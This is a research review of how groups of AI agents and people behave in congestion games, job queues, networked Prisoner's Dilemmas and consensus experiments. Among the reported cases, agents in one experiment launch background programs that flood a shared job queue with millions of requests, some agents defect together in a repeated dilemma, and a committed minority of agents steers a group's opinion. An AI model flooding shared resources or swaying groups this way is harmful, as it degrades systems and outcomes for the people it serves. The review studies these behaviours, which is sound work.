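Summaries, regrets and less information about others all brought the agents closer to equilibrium. The experiment was based on a 2009 study by Rapoport and colleagues, in which an average of 14.8 out of 18 people took the shortcut. The agents with summaries and regrets were therefore closer to equilibrium than people were. Agents given a summary of their own choices and payoffs behaved most like people.

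Showing an agent its regrets makes this particular game much easier. The regret for the shortcut is always zero, so the agent hardly needs to work out which route is best.

In Braess's network, where the equilibrium is bad for everyone, the agents with summaries played closer to equilibrium and generally earned less than those with full transcripts. In the two-route network, where the equilibrium is also the best outcome, the agents with summaries earned much more. The split between the two routes was close to even on average with most formats, but there were large swings between rounds. With full transcripts, the emptier route had only about 15% of the agents in an average round, compared with about 40% with summaries. The researchers looked at some of the agents' reasoning and noticed that those with full transcripts often reacted only to the latest round. They offer this as an anecdotal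 explanation for the swings.

Adding a single sentence can have as large an effect as the format of the history. In the two-road game, Ezaki and colleagues gave agents a daily tip that named the emptier road, and the typical travel time was 64 minutes. When they added a warning that many drivers were expected to see the tip and switch, travel time rose to 95 minutes. The agents all used the same model, and nearly all of them stayed on the crowded road to avoid a rush to the other road that didn't happen. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any agent on the crowded road could have cut its journey from 95 to 26 minutes by switching alone. None of the ten groups broke out of this pattern within 100 rounds.

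The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With reasoning on, groups of GPT-5.4 mini agents that saw the warning averaged 70 to 75 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. All the prompts asked agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this kind of second-guessing.

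### Who bears the cost

People did much better in the same game. Ezaki and colleagues recruited twelve groups of 20, who stayed near an even split and averaged about 62 minutes, with or without the warning. The researchers then mixed people with GPT agents and showed them all the warning. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, and averaged 44 minutes while the agents averaged 80. The overall average was 71 minutes, far better than the 96 minutes of all-agent groups, but almost all of the remaining delay fell on the agents and would fall on anyone they acted for.

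Michailidis and colleagues show that costs can also be unequal between groups of simple learners that start from different places. They simulated 200 Q-learners, half from each of two starting points, and let one group learn up to five times as fast as the other. They based this difference in speed on evidence that wealthier people explore more and can adapt more quickly.

Their first network is a version of Braess's with two starting points. When both groups learned at the same rate, neither had a lasting advantage. When the rates differed, the faster group had shorter journeys, especially after the shortcut opened. This result is hard to interpret because the paper reports that the shortcut raises the equilibrium total from 300 to 400, but the paper's cost formulas give 400 with or without the shortcut.

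The second network is a simplified map of the Amsterdam metro, with commuters travelling from the west and the east to the central station. At equilibrium, each new line lowers both total cost and inequality. The average cost for western commuters exceeds that for eastern commuters by 27 units without the North–South line, by about 14 with it, and by less than 5 with a hypothetical further line. The price of anarchy is 1 in all three cases.

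The learners did not always achieve this. With the North–South line in place, western commuters had longer journeys than at equilibrium if eastern commuters learned faster than they did. With the hypothetical line, some combinations of learning rates left the whole system permanently inefficient. A planner who looked only at the equilibrium would miss both problems.

### A flooded job queue

Congestion can be much worse when an agent can add to it with almost no effort. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

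As with Braess's shortcut, each agent's choice makes sense on its own. Sending another request may improve an agent's chance of getting the next free slot. If every agent sends more requests, nobody's chance improves, and the extra requests use up bandwidth. The two figures do not measure how much capacity the agents wasted, because that depends on how many jobs the system could have handled without the extra requests. Anthropic suggests giving agents a central forum where they can agree on protocols, but expects the forum's success to depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and on how readily the model collaborates.

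*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) measured the waste in a smaller system. In the final round, nine agents each had one job left. One server could take six jobs and the other could take two. The agents saw a record showing that the larger server had just completed a job, although a status report still listed it as unavailable. With four of the five models tested, nearly all the agents chose the larger server, so they completed only about six of a possible eight jobs. If the other eight agents chose the larger server, an agent had a six-in-nine chance of completing its job there but was certain to complete it at the smaller one.

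The researchers then gave each agent a different random number, with no instructions on how to use it. This raised the average to 7.25 jobs for two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but made little or no difference for two others. Crowding did no harm if only six jobs were left or if the agents had a second round to try again.

Using a mixture of models may not have the same benefit. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that greater model diversity increased overload when resources were scarce, although it helped bring overload close to zero when they were plentiful. The agents in that study knew neither the capacity of the resource nor how many others wanted it.

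### Tolls and payoff sharing

Random numbers leave the payoffs unchanged. Economists usually propose changing them with a toll equal to the cost a driver imposes on everyone else. On a link that costs 10n with n users, each driver adds 10 to the cost of the other n − 1, so the toll is 10(n − 1). The link's terms in the potential function then become 10k + 10(k − 1) for k from 1 to n, and their sum is 10n², the total travel cost of the link's users. With these tolls on every link, the potential function equals the total travel cost of the whole network, so a driver who lowers its own cost, including tolls, always reduces that total.

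In Braess's network, the best arrangement has ten drivers on each of the two busy links, so the toll on each link is 90. Drivers on the old routes have travel costs of 310 and pay 90 in tolls, for a total of 400. The two drivers on the shortcut have travel costs of 200 and pay 180 in tolls, for a total of 380. No driver gains by switching, but every driver's total is higher than the 360 it was without tolls. The drivers are better off only if the operator returns the money. Dividing the 1,800 collected equally gives each driver 100, which lowers the final costs to 300 and 280.

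The operator therefore has to count the users of every link, know how delay on each link rises with use, and collect payments. It also has to know how much agents value time relative to money, and its refunds must not depend on the route an agent takes. The equivalent for a job queue would be a charge for each request, which would require agents to have limited budgets.

Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, developed an earlier alternative that needs no operator and no outside money. Each agent divides its loss among all the agents according to a set of weights, which leaves the total unchanged, and then learns to reduce the mixture of losses it has received. At first an agent keeps 99% of its own loss, and it adjusts its weights only when its loss is not falling. The researchers derived this rule from the same kind of argument as the proof of the 5/2 bound, applied only to strategies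 close to the agents' current ones.

In a test on a Braess network with four drivers, a free shortcut raised the equilibrium journey from 65 to 80 minutes. Ordinary learners ended up at 80 minutes, while learners that shared losses came close to the best possible average.

The method requires agents to report their losses to one another honestly, accept the mixing rule and train on the result. The main experiments involved at most ten agents, and Gemp and colleagues left very large groups to future work. The method also does not apply directly to language-model agents with fixed weights.

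Both remedies assume that agents respond to their payoffs. The GPT agents that saw the warning in the two-road game kept passing up a saving of 69 minutes, so a toll might not have changed their choices.

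## Cooperation between neighbours in a network

Tolls and loss sharing encourage cooperation by changing the players' payoffs. Cooperation can sometimes survive without such changes if players deal with only a few neighbours and copy the ones who do well. Researchers usually study this with a Prisoner's Dilemma on a graph.

In the simplest version, a cooperator loses c for each neighbour, and each neighbour gains b, where b is larger than c. A defector loses nothing and provides nothing. If i of a player's k neighbours cooperate, the player gets bi − ck by cooperating and bi by defecting. Defecting therefore earns ck more whatever the neighbours do, so the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to defect. Cooperation here means only that neighbours help one another, which can harm outsiders, as when sellers keep prices high together.

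A Q-learner that tracks only its own rewards will learn that defecting earns it more than cooperating. If cooperating reduces its reward by c = 1 per neighbour and the exploration rate T is 1, it eventually cooperates 12% of the time with two neighbours and 2% of the time with four, however large the benefit to those neighbours is. Cooperation is more likely if players copy successful neighbours.

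### How a cluster of cooperators survives

Suppose players stand in a ring, b is 3 and c is 1. A row of several cooperators borders a row of defectors. Their payoffs depend on where they stand:

- A cooperator inside the row has two cooperating neighbours and gets 6 − 2 = 4.
- The cooperator at the edge has one and gets 3 − 2 = 1.
- The defector next to it gets 3.
- Defectors further away get 0.

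At the boundary, the defector earns more than the cooperator beside it. But suppose that one player, chosen at random, leaves at each step, and its two neighbours compete to fill the place with their own strategy. The neighbour with the higher payoff has the better chance. If the defector at the edge leaves, a cooperator earning 1 competes against a defector earning 0, so the row of cooperators is more likely to grow than not. If the cooperator at the edge leaves, a cooperator earning 4 competes against a defector earning 3, so the row is more likely to keep its length than to shrink. In both cases the cooperator's payoff exceeds the defector's by b − 2c, which is positive only if b/c is greater than 2.

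Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, extended this to other networks. They found that selection favours cooperation if

b/c > k,

where k is the number of neighbours each player has. The reason is that copying puts cooperators next to other cooperators. When a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours. This extra neighbour is worth b, while the cooperator pays c for each of its k neighbours.

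Selection "favours" cooperation here if a single cooperator among N − 1 defectors has a better than 1/N chance of eventually taking over the whole population, which is the chance it would have if strategies made no difference to payoffs. With 100 players, selection can favour cooperation even if a lone cooperator takes over only slightly more than one time in a hundred.

The condition also depends on how players replace or copy one another. The table shows whether selection favours cooperation when b/c is 3.

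| How strategies spread | Condition | Two neighbours | Four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death–birth: a random player leaves and its neighbours compete for the place | b/c > k | Yes (3 > 2) | No (3 < 4) |
| Imitation: a random player keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, with higher payoffs more likely to win | b/c > k + 2 | No (3 < 4) | No (3 < 6) |
| Birth–death: a player, more likely a successful one, replaces a random neighbour with its copy | Never met | No | No |

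Under birth–death updating, the high payoffs inside a cluster of cooperators don't help cooperation spread, because only the two players at the boundary matter and the defector there always earns more.

This difference could matter for software agents. Replacing a failed agent with a copy of one of its more successful neighbours is close to death–birth updating. If an operator instead copies successful agents over randomly chosen neighbours, that is birth–death updating, which never favours cooperation in this game.

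The rule assumes that selection is weak, meaning that payoffs only slightly affect who gets copied. It also assumes a fixed network, a population much larger than k, and players who always cooperate or always defect. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculated the result exactly for the ring and used approximations for other networks. In their simulations with 100 and 500 players, the condition was necessary but not always sufficient.

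If players have different numbers of neighbours, k is the average, and the rule is less accurate. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) replaces k with an "effective degree" for networks where links differ in strength but each player's links have the same total strength. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* finds that cooperation needs a lower ratio if well-connected players revise their strategies less often than others.

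### Hubs, and games in which structure hurts

Some networks have a few hubs, players with far more neighbours than the rest. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* reports that cooperation survives significantly better in such networks under strong selection, where payoffs largely decide whose strategies get copied.

Hubs can have this effect because they add up payoffs from many games. Suppose b is 3, c is 1, and 12 of a hub's 16 neighbours cooperate. The hub gets 36 − 16 = 20 if it cooperates, while a defector with two neighbours gets 6 at most. The hub's neighbours therefore tend to copy it, and its payoff rises as more of them cooperate. A defecting hub would get 36 at first, but its payoff would fall towards zero as its neighbours copied it.

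The advantage of networks with hubs depends on how players' payoffs are calculated. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* subtracts an amount from a player's payoff for every game they play, and finds that hubs help cooperation when this deduction is small. The deduction is the same for cooperators and defectors, so it doesn't change which action earns more. But a hub plays many games, so the deductions may lower its total payoff enough that its neighbours no longer copy it.

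Network structure can also hinder cooperation. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) cites Hauert and Doebeli's finding that the effect of structure depends on the game. Their example was the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind the same snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. Each driver therefore does best by doing the opposite of the other, but copying tends to make neighbours act alike.

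### An experiment with 1,229 students

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, tested how network structure affects cooperation. The players were final-year students from 42 high schools in Aragón, Spain, according to *Gender Differences in Cooperation*. The researchers placed 625 students on a square lattice, where each had four neighbours, and 604 on a network with hubs, where each had between 2 and 16.

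In each round, students chose either to cooperate or to defect with all their neighbours, and then saw what those neighbours had done and earned. Two cooperators got 7 each, a defector got 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector got 0. Cooperating therefore earned 3 less than defecting against a cooperator and the same against a defector, so the b/c rule doesn't apply directly. But simulations in which players copy successful neighbours had predicted high cooperation with these payoffs, especially on the network with hubs.

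Over 51 rounds, cooperation dropped quickly from about 60% to 40% and then drifted down to about 30%. The curves for the two networks were nearly identical. Cooperation did not vary significantly with the number of neighbours a student had, although there were too few hubs to say much about them.

In a second treatment of 59 rounds, the researchers shuffled everyone's neighbours after each round, and cooperation was low from the start. Keeping the same neighbours may therefore have helped a little, but the same students played both treatments in sequence, so their earlier experience could also explain the difference.

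*Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) also found no significant effect of network topology. Groups of 24 people on five different networks decided how much to contribute to a shared benefit. These results conflict with the claim, cited in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, that changing the network typically shifts cooperation among humans.

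### Why the revision rule matters

The students did not seem to copy successful neighbours. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that differences in neighbours' payoffs did not predict a student's next choice, even though the payoffs were on the screen. Many students followed a pattern called moody conditional cooperation. After cooperating, they were more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours had cooperated. After defecting, they were no more likely to cooperate if many neighbours had done so, and may even have been less likely. A few students cooperated or defected almost all the time.

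This could explain why the simulations were wrong. Suppose half of a large lattice cooperates and the other half defects, with a straight boundary between them. A defector at the boundary has one cooperating neighbour and gets 10, while the cooperator next to it has three and gets 21. In the best-known simulations, by Nowak and May in 1992, each player copies its highest-earning neighbour, so the defector would switch and the cooperators would gain a row. A student in the defector's position has just defected, as have three of the four neighbours. Under the moody rule, the cooperator's higher payoff gives the student no reason to switch.

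A rule based on actions can also make the pattern of links irrelevant. Suppose the chance that a player cooperates rises linearly with the share of its neighbours who cooperated. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, the average of these shares is the overall cooperation rate. The next round's rate then depends only on the current one, regardless of who is linked to whom. The students' rule also depended on their own last action, so this argument holds only approximately for them.

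*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had already predicted the result. It used rules seen in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, a lattice experiment by Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), and found the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in an unstructured population. However, *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) shows that a different model also fits the students' behaviour, one in which players weigh their own gain against conforming to a norm.

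### Language models with personalities

*NetworkGames*, which first appeared in November 2025, gave each agent one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. In the main experiments, 50 agents used Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. Unlike the students, an agent could cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another. In the table, the cooperation rate is the share of links on which both agents cooperated. Clustering measures how often an agent's neighbours are also linked to each other.

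| Network | Cooperation over 20 rounds | Cooperation over 100 rounds | Clustering | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular (four neighbours each) | 47.8% | 52.1% | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| Small-world, 10% rewiring | 45.6% | 45.6% | 0.34 | 3.6 |
| Small-world, 50% rewiring | 36.7% | 44.4% | 0.14 | 3.0 |
| Hubs | 42.0% | 46.9% | 0.26 | 2.5 |

The paper's measurements don't support its conclusion that random shortcuts between distant agents break up the tight clusters that protect cooperators in the regular network. The regular network has the least clustering of the four, and its paths are about as short as those in the heavily rewired network. The regular network is also the only one in which every agent has the same number of neighbours, but the experiments did not test whether this affects cooperation.

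The differences between networks are also fairly small. The regular network had the highest cooperation rate with all three random seeds, and again with 100 and 300 agents. But over 20 rounds its rate ranged from 48% to 65% depending on the seed, a wider gap than between any two networks with the same seed. Changing the model had a much larger effect. Cooperation was 13% to 18% with Gemma 3 and only 5% to 6% with Qwen 2.5. With Gemma 3, the network with hubs had the highest rate.

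The effect of topology also depended on the prompt telling agents what share of their neighbours had cooperated in the last round. Without this information, cooperation was between 23% and 25% on all four networks. This makes sense because agents chose a separate action for each neighbour, so only this information linked one game to another.

The personalities assigned to hubs had a large effect on cooperation. With random personalities, cooperation on the network with hubs was 43.8%. It rose to 67.5% when the five best-connected agents were all "Consuls", and fell to 28.0% when they were all "Commanders". However, the Consul prompt includes the words "Value harmony and cooperation", so the result partly shows that agents cooperate when their prompt tells them to value cooperation. Hubs also take part in many games, so changing their behaviour changes the overall rate even if no other agent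 copies them.

There is some evidence from human players that it matters who occupies the hubs. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* studied ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to divide money and the other can reject the offer. Offers became fairer when hubs went to people who had already shown a strong preference for fairness. The researchers measured this preference rather than writing it into a prompt.

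### Repeating the student experiment with language models

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, June 2026) repeated the student experiment with language models, using the same networks, payoffs and number of rounds. The prompts called the two actions "GREEN" and "BROWN" to make the Prisoner's Dilemma harder to recognise. Nine open-weight models produced very different levels of cooperation on the lattice. The researchers used Llama 4 for the main comparison because its results were closest to the students', so some of the agreement between the model and the students comes from that choice.

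The table compares how often the students and the Llama 4 agents cooperated. The spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, in percentage points.

| Condition | Students' average | Agents' average | Students' spread | Agents' spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Hubs | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Lattice, shuffled neighbours | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
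| Hubs, shuffled neighbours | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

As a group, the agents behaved somewhat like the students. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and when neighbours were fixed, it was similar on both networks. Individual agents resembled individual students much less. If identical agents each cooperated at random 29% of the time for 51 rounds, their cooperation rates would have a spread of about 6 percentage points by chance. The spread on the lattice was barely larger, so the agents there behaved almost as if they were identical. The wider spread on the fixed network with hubs may reflect the agents' different numbers of neighbours.

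The agents also followed a different rule from the students. On the lattice, the agents' chance of cooperating again after cooperating in a round differed from the students' by about 40 percentage points. After defecting, the agents responded to cooperating neighbours in the opposite way to the students.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then replaced some agents with players that chose at random, because some students may have done so. They focus on a version with 20% random players, but in their supplementary results for the lattice, the match was closer when many more players were random. With 60%, the typical error in the group's cooperation rate fell from 9.8 to 4.9 points. With 90%, the error in behaviour after cooperating fell from 40 points to less than 4, although only 10% of the players were still language-model agents. A close match is therefore weak evidence that a language model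 makes decisions as people do.

### When a simulation matches the group but not its members

Very different populations can have the same average rate of cooperation. If 37% of choices are cooperative, 37% of players may always cooperate while the rest never do, or every player may cooperate 37% of the time. Moving the most cooperative players to the hubs could make every hub a reliable cooperator in the first population, but it would change nothing in the second, because all its players are equally cooperative.

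A simulation can therefore reproduce the past but wrongly predict the effect of a change. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues suggest that a match at group level may be enough to forecast a total under similar conditions, but not to predict how individuals will respond to new incentives. Uniform behaviour is also a concern when the agents do not represent people, because identical agents may all defect at once.

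The results of the two language-model studies seem to conflict on how much an agent's assigned identity matters. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues told some agents that they were high-school students, gave some a gender, and gave others both, with little effect on the results. In *NetworkGames*, pairs of agents cooperated 49% of the time when given personalities and only 7% of the time when given no information about personality. The results probably differ because many of the personality types suggest whether to cooperate, while being a student suggests little about it. Agents given only the name of their personality type, without a detailed description, still behaved very differently from one another.

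Past play had much less influence in *NetworkGames*. When the researcher removed the record of earlier rounds from the pairwise games, average cooperation stayed at 49%. The agents therefore mostly acted out their assigned types and showed little sign of rewarding cooperation or punishing defection.

The prompts in the replication told agents that their neighbours were humans, when they were actually other agents. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that this substantially affected behaviour, so the measured cooperation rates may not apply to agents that know they are dealing with other AI systems.

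## Agreement nobody instructed: consensus, conventions and conformity

When Llama 4 agents repeated the student experiment on the lattice, they all cooperated at nearly the same rate. They may have coordinated, or their behaviour may merely have been correlated.

A shared pattern counts as emergent coordination if nobody specified it and the agents produced it by responding to one another. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires the pattern to come from purely local interactions. That rules out cases where agents are rewarded for group-wide agreement or see a report of what the whole group is doing.

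### Influence or correlation

Researchers can distinguish influence from correlated behaviour by removing anything that lets one agent notice another, such as messages, shared files or payoffs that depend on what others do. If the pattern then disappears, it depended on influence; otherwise, the agents were only acting alike.

Anthropic describes an early version of an experiment in which agents built a fantasy game together. Thirty agents that used the same model came online at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

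Anthropic presents this as an example of how little agents vary, but doesn't report a run in which the agents couldn't see each other's choices. The timing suggests that they chose the same name because they are alike, since agents that all start together have little to copy. If an agent working alone picks this name 60% of the time, about 18 of 30 isolated agents will pick it. Researchers could test this by giving each agent its own code repository and no forum, then counting again. The number might even rise, because isolated agents couldn't see that a name was taken and so would have less reason to choose another.

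A second example from Anthropic comes closer to a proper test. Agents in a writing workshop had no guidance on what to write about, yet several agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Influence between agents in the same run can't explain why the title recurred across runs.

Repeating an experiment can help show whether agents agree because they share a preference or because they copy one another. Isolated agents with a shared preference will produce roughly the same result each time. Agents that copy one another may settle on different names in different runs, because chance events early in a run determine which name spreads.

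### How agents agree on a letter

The best-known evidence of influence comes from *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, *Science Advances*, 2026). An earlier version, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), describes the method in detail. The researchers tested ten models in groups of up to 1,000 agents. The agents chose between two meaningless options, the letters k and z, and half of each group started with each letter. At every step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the other agents' current choices and replied with its own choice. Agents had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree.

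In groups of 50 agents with about ten turns each, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents reached unanimity in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never did.

A shared preference for one letter can't explain this, because the researchers randomly swapped the letters between steps. Without the list, each agent would effectively choose at random, and 50 random choices would almost never all match. The agreement therefore came from the agents' influence on each other. But it doesn't meet the strict definition of emergence, because every agent saw the whole group's choices. The experiment also isn't a game, because the agents had no payoffs.

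De Marzo and colleagues describe the state of the group by a number m, the share of agents on the first option minus the share on the second. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 is an even split. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chooses the first option is close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)].

The majority force, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. If β is 1.5 and the group is split 75 to 25, the agent joins the majority 82% of the time. Unlike the other models, GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes went against a small majority.

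An agent that chooses the first option with probability P contributes P − (1 − P) to m on average, which equals tanh(βm). The group is therefore in balance when

m = tanh(βm).

An even split, m = 0, always satisfies this equation. If β is 1 or less, it is the only solution, and the group fluctuates around it. If β is above 1, the even split becomes unstable and two new solutions appear, one with a majority on each side. At β = 1.5, these are m = ±0.86, a majority of about 93%.

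The 101 Q-learners on a complete graph followed the same equation, with β equal to 50/T. That equation came from the Q-learners' payoffs and learning rule, whereas De Marzo and colleagues fitted theirs to language models' choices.

Unanimity requires a larger β than a majority does. Even if everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other option with probability of about exp(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × exp(−2β) dissenters at any time. The group reaches unanimity quickly only if this number is below about one, so β must exceed roughly ½ ln N.

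| Majority force β | Majority at balance | Largest group likely to become unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 20 |
| 2 | 98% | 55 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 400 |
| 3.5 | 99.9% | 1,100 |

For most models, β falls as the group grows, while the β needed for unanimity rises. De Marzo and colleagues estimate a model's group-size limit as the point where the two cross, which is about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested, so its limit is unknown.

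All ten models date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out in June 2024. The limit on group size generally rose with a model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, so newer models may be able to agree in larger groups, but this trend is based on only a handful of models.

AlphaGalileo's press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* compares these limits with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can supposedly maintain relationships. But Dunbar's number doesn't measure how many people can agree on a letter. The researchers did not test people on that task, and 1,000 people might also find it easy if each were shown everyone else's choice.

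### When the agents prefer one option

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) repeats this kind of experiment with nine models. Instead of meaningless letters, it uses 100 pairs of opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", which are closer to most real choices. It also replaces βm in the formula with β(m + h), where h measures the agents' own bias towards the first opinion.

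If β is large enough compared with h, a group can get stuck on the opinion its members would normally reject. Suppose β is 3 and h is 0.4. An agent that sees an even split chooses its preferred opinion 92% of the time. But if nearly everyone starts on the other opinion, the group will stay there with a majority of about 96%, because each agent sees almost all the others holding that opinion.

With Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the range where this can happen. When 50 Gemma agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they favoured the first if they started evenly split, but nearly always settled on the second if 90% of them started with it. With the two energy options, they always returned to renewable energy.

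Temporary pressure can have the same effect. The researchers added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50 and later removed them. On the gender question, the group kept the opinion the stubborn agents had supported. On the energy question, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

The paper's abstract refers to "small numbers of adversarial agents", but 35 stubborn agents added to 50 ordinary ones make up 41% of the group. "Misaligned" here means only that the group settled on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. On a disputed political question like the one about gender, neither answer is clearly a safety failure.

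### Conventions that form in pairs

In a naming game, agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same word, without seeing the whole group. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli used groups of 24 agents and ten letters in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five encounters, and the prompt mentioned a partner but not a group.

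With three of the four models, the whole group was using a single letter by round 15. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from 26 letters also reached agreement. These conventions do meet the strict definition, because agents were rewarded only for matching their current partner.

Some letters became the convention more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. When Llama 3.1 agents chose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third encounter, they picked it 56.3% of the time. The difference came from how the model reacted to failure. After failing with M and then Q, agents went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, they went back to Q only 45% of the time. More encounters then succeeded with M, which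 made agents more likely to use it again.

Testing a single agent can reveal this bias, but only with the right histories, not an empty one. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, and used these probabilities to simulate groups. The simulations closely matched groups of real language-model agents and could include many more agents.

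Interaction could strengthen or reverse agents' individual preferences, or create a preference where they had none. For example, individual agents had nearly the same slight preferences between "her" and "his" in all four models tested, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. For a given model and choice of words, every group above a certain size that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000.

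These results mean that a pilot with a few agents may not show what a large group will do. Getting the same outcome in every run also doesn't rule out that the agents influenced each other, so repeating an experiment can't replace cutting the channel between them.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how large a committed minority, whose agents always used the other letter, had to be to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was established. The lowest share, 2%, was one agent in a group of 48 that had settled on the weaker letter. With Llama 3.1, groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

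### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may just have been reproducing their training data, which probably includes the scientific literature on coordination games. When Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Many also predicted that the players would converge. A second objection is that the simulation's rules make agents favour the last word that produced a match, which makes agreement trivial.

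Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that the models treated the game as one against a single partner. In a group, sticking with the first successful letter would prevent agreement, because different pairs would settle on different letters. The theory also doesn't specify which letter to choose, and an agent following a memorised script would not give up an established convention when a minority pushed for another.

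The reply argues convincingly that the agents influenced one another, but it is weaker on why they responded as they did, since training data may well have taught them to repeat what worked. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination is an important problem for this kind of research. In their informal tests of the ultimatum game, most models attributed their choices to published studies. The naming-game results are therefore better evidence about groups of language models than about how human conventions form.

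### Predicting what everyone else will do

Some products become more valuable as more people use them, so a buyer has to predict how many others will buy. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 agents, mainly using GPT-5, in such a market. Each agent had a basic value for taking part, from 0 to 49. Its payoff was that value, plus 0.25 or 0.75 for every participant, minus the price.

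Economic theory predicts a "fulfilled expectation equilibrium", in which all agents expect the same number of participants and that number turns out to be right. Suppose the price is 27.49 and each expected participant adds 0.25 to the value of taking part. If everyone expects 30 participants, an agent with a basic value of 20 gains 20 + 7.5 − 27.49 = 0.01 and takes part, while an agent with a basic value of 19 would lose money. The 30 agents with basic values from 20 to 49 therefore take part, which matches the expectation.

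Without any history, the GPT-5 agents did not reach a shared expectation. Their forecasts were too low at low prices and too high at high prices. The typical error was 6.7 participants when each participant added 0.25, and 14.0 when each added 0.75. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because the correct forecast is the whole group of 50 at the lowest price, which leaves almost no room to guess too high, and 0 at the highest price, which leaves no room to guess too low.

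A record of earlier rounds helped if prices had moved steadily in one direction. With rising prices and the longest record, the errors fell to 2.2 and 5.2. When prices swung up and down towards a middle value, the error with the stronger effect was still 13.9. The agents therefore needed a simple trend to follow. They could have calculated the equilibrium from the payoffs if they had known how the basic values were distributed.

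### When acting alike does harm

Agreement on a letter is harmless, but the same tendencies can do damage elsewhere. Anthropic ran a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents could communicate. The agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. A group with more varied strategies would probably have maintained some cooperation.

It isn't clear whether the agents talked one another into defecting or reached the same decision separately. Anthropic attributes the result, like the identical branch names and the flooded job queue, to agents being too similar, but gives no figures and no comparison with agents that couldn't communicate. If agents that couldn't communicate also defected in the same round, the cause would be their similarity, and restricting messages would not help.

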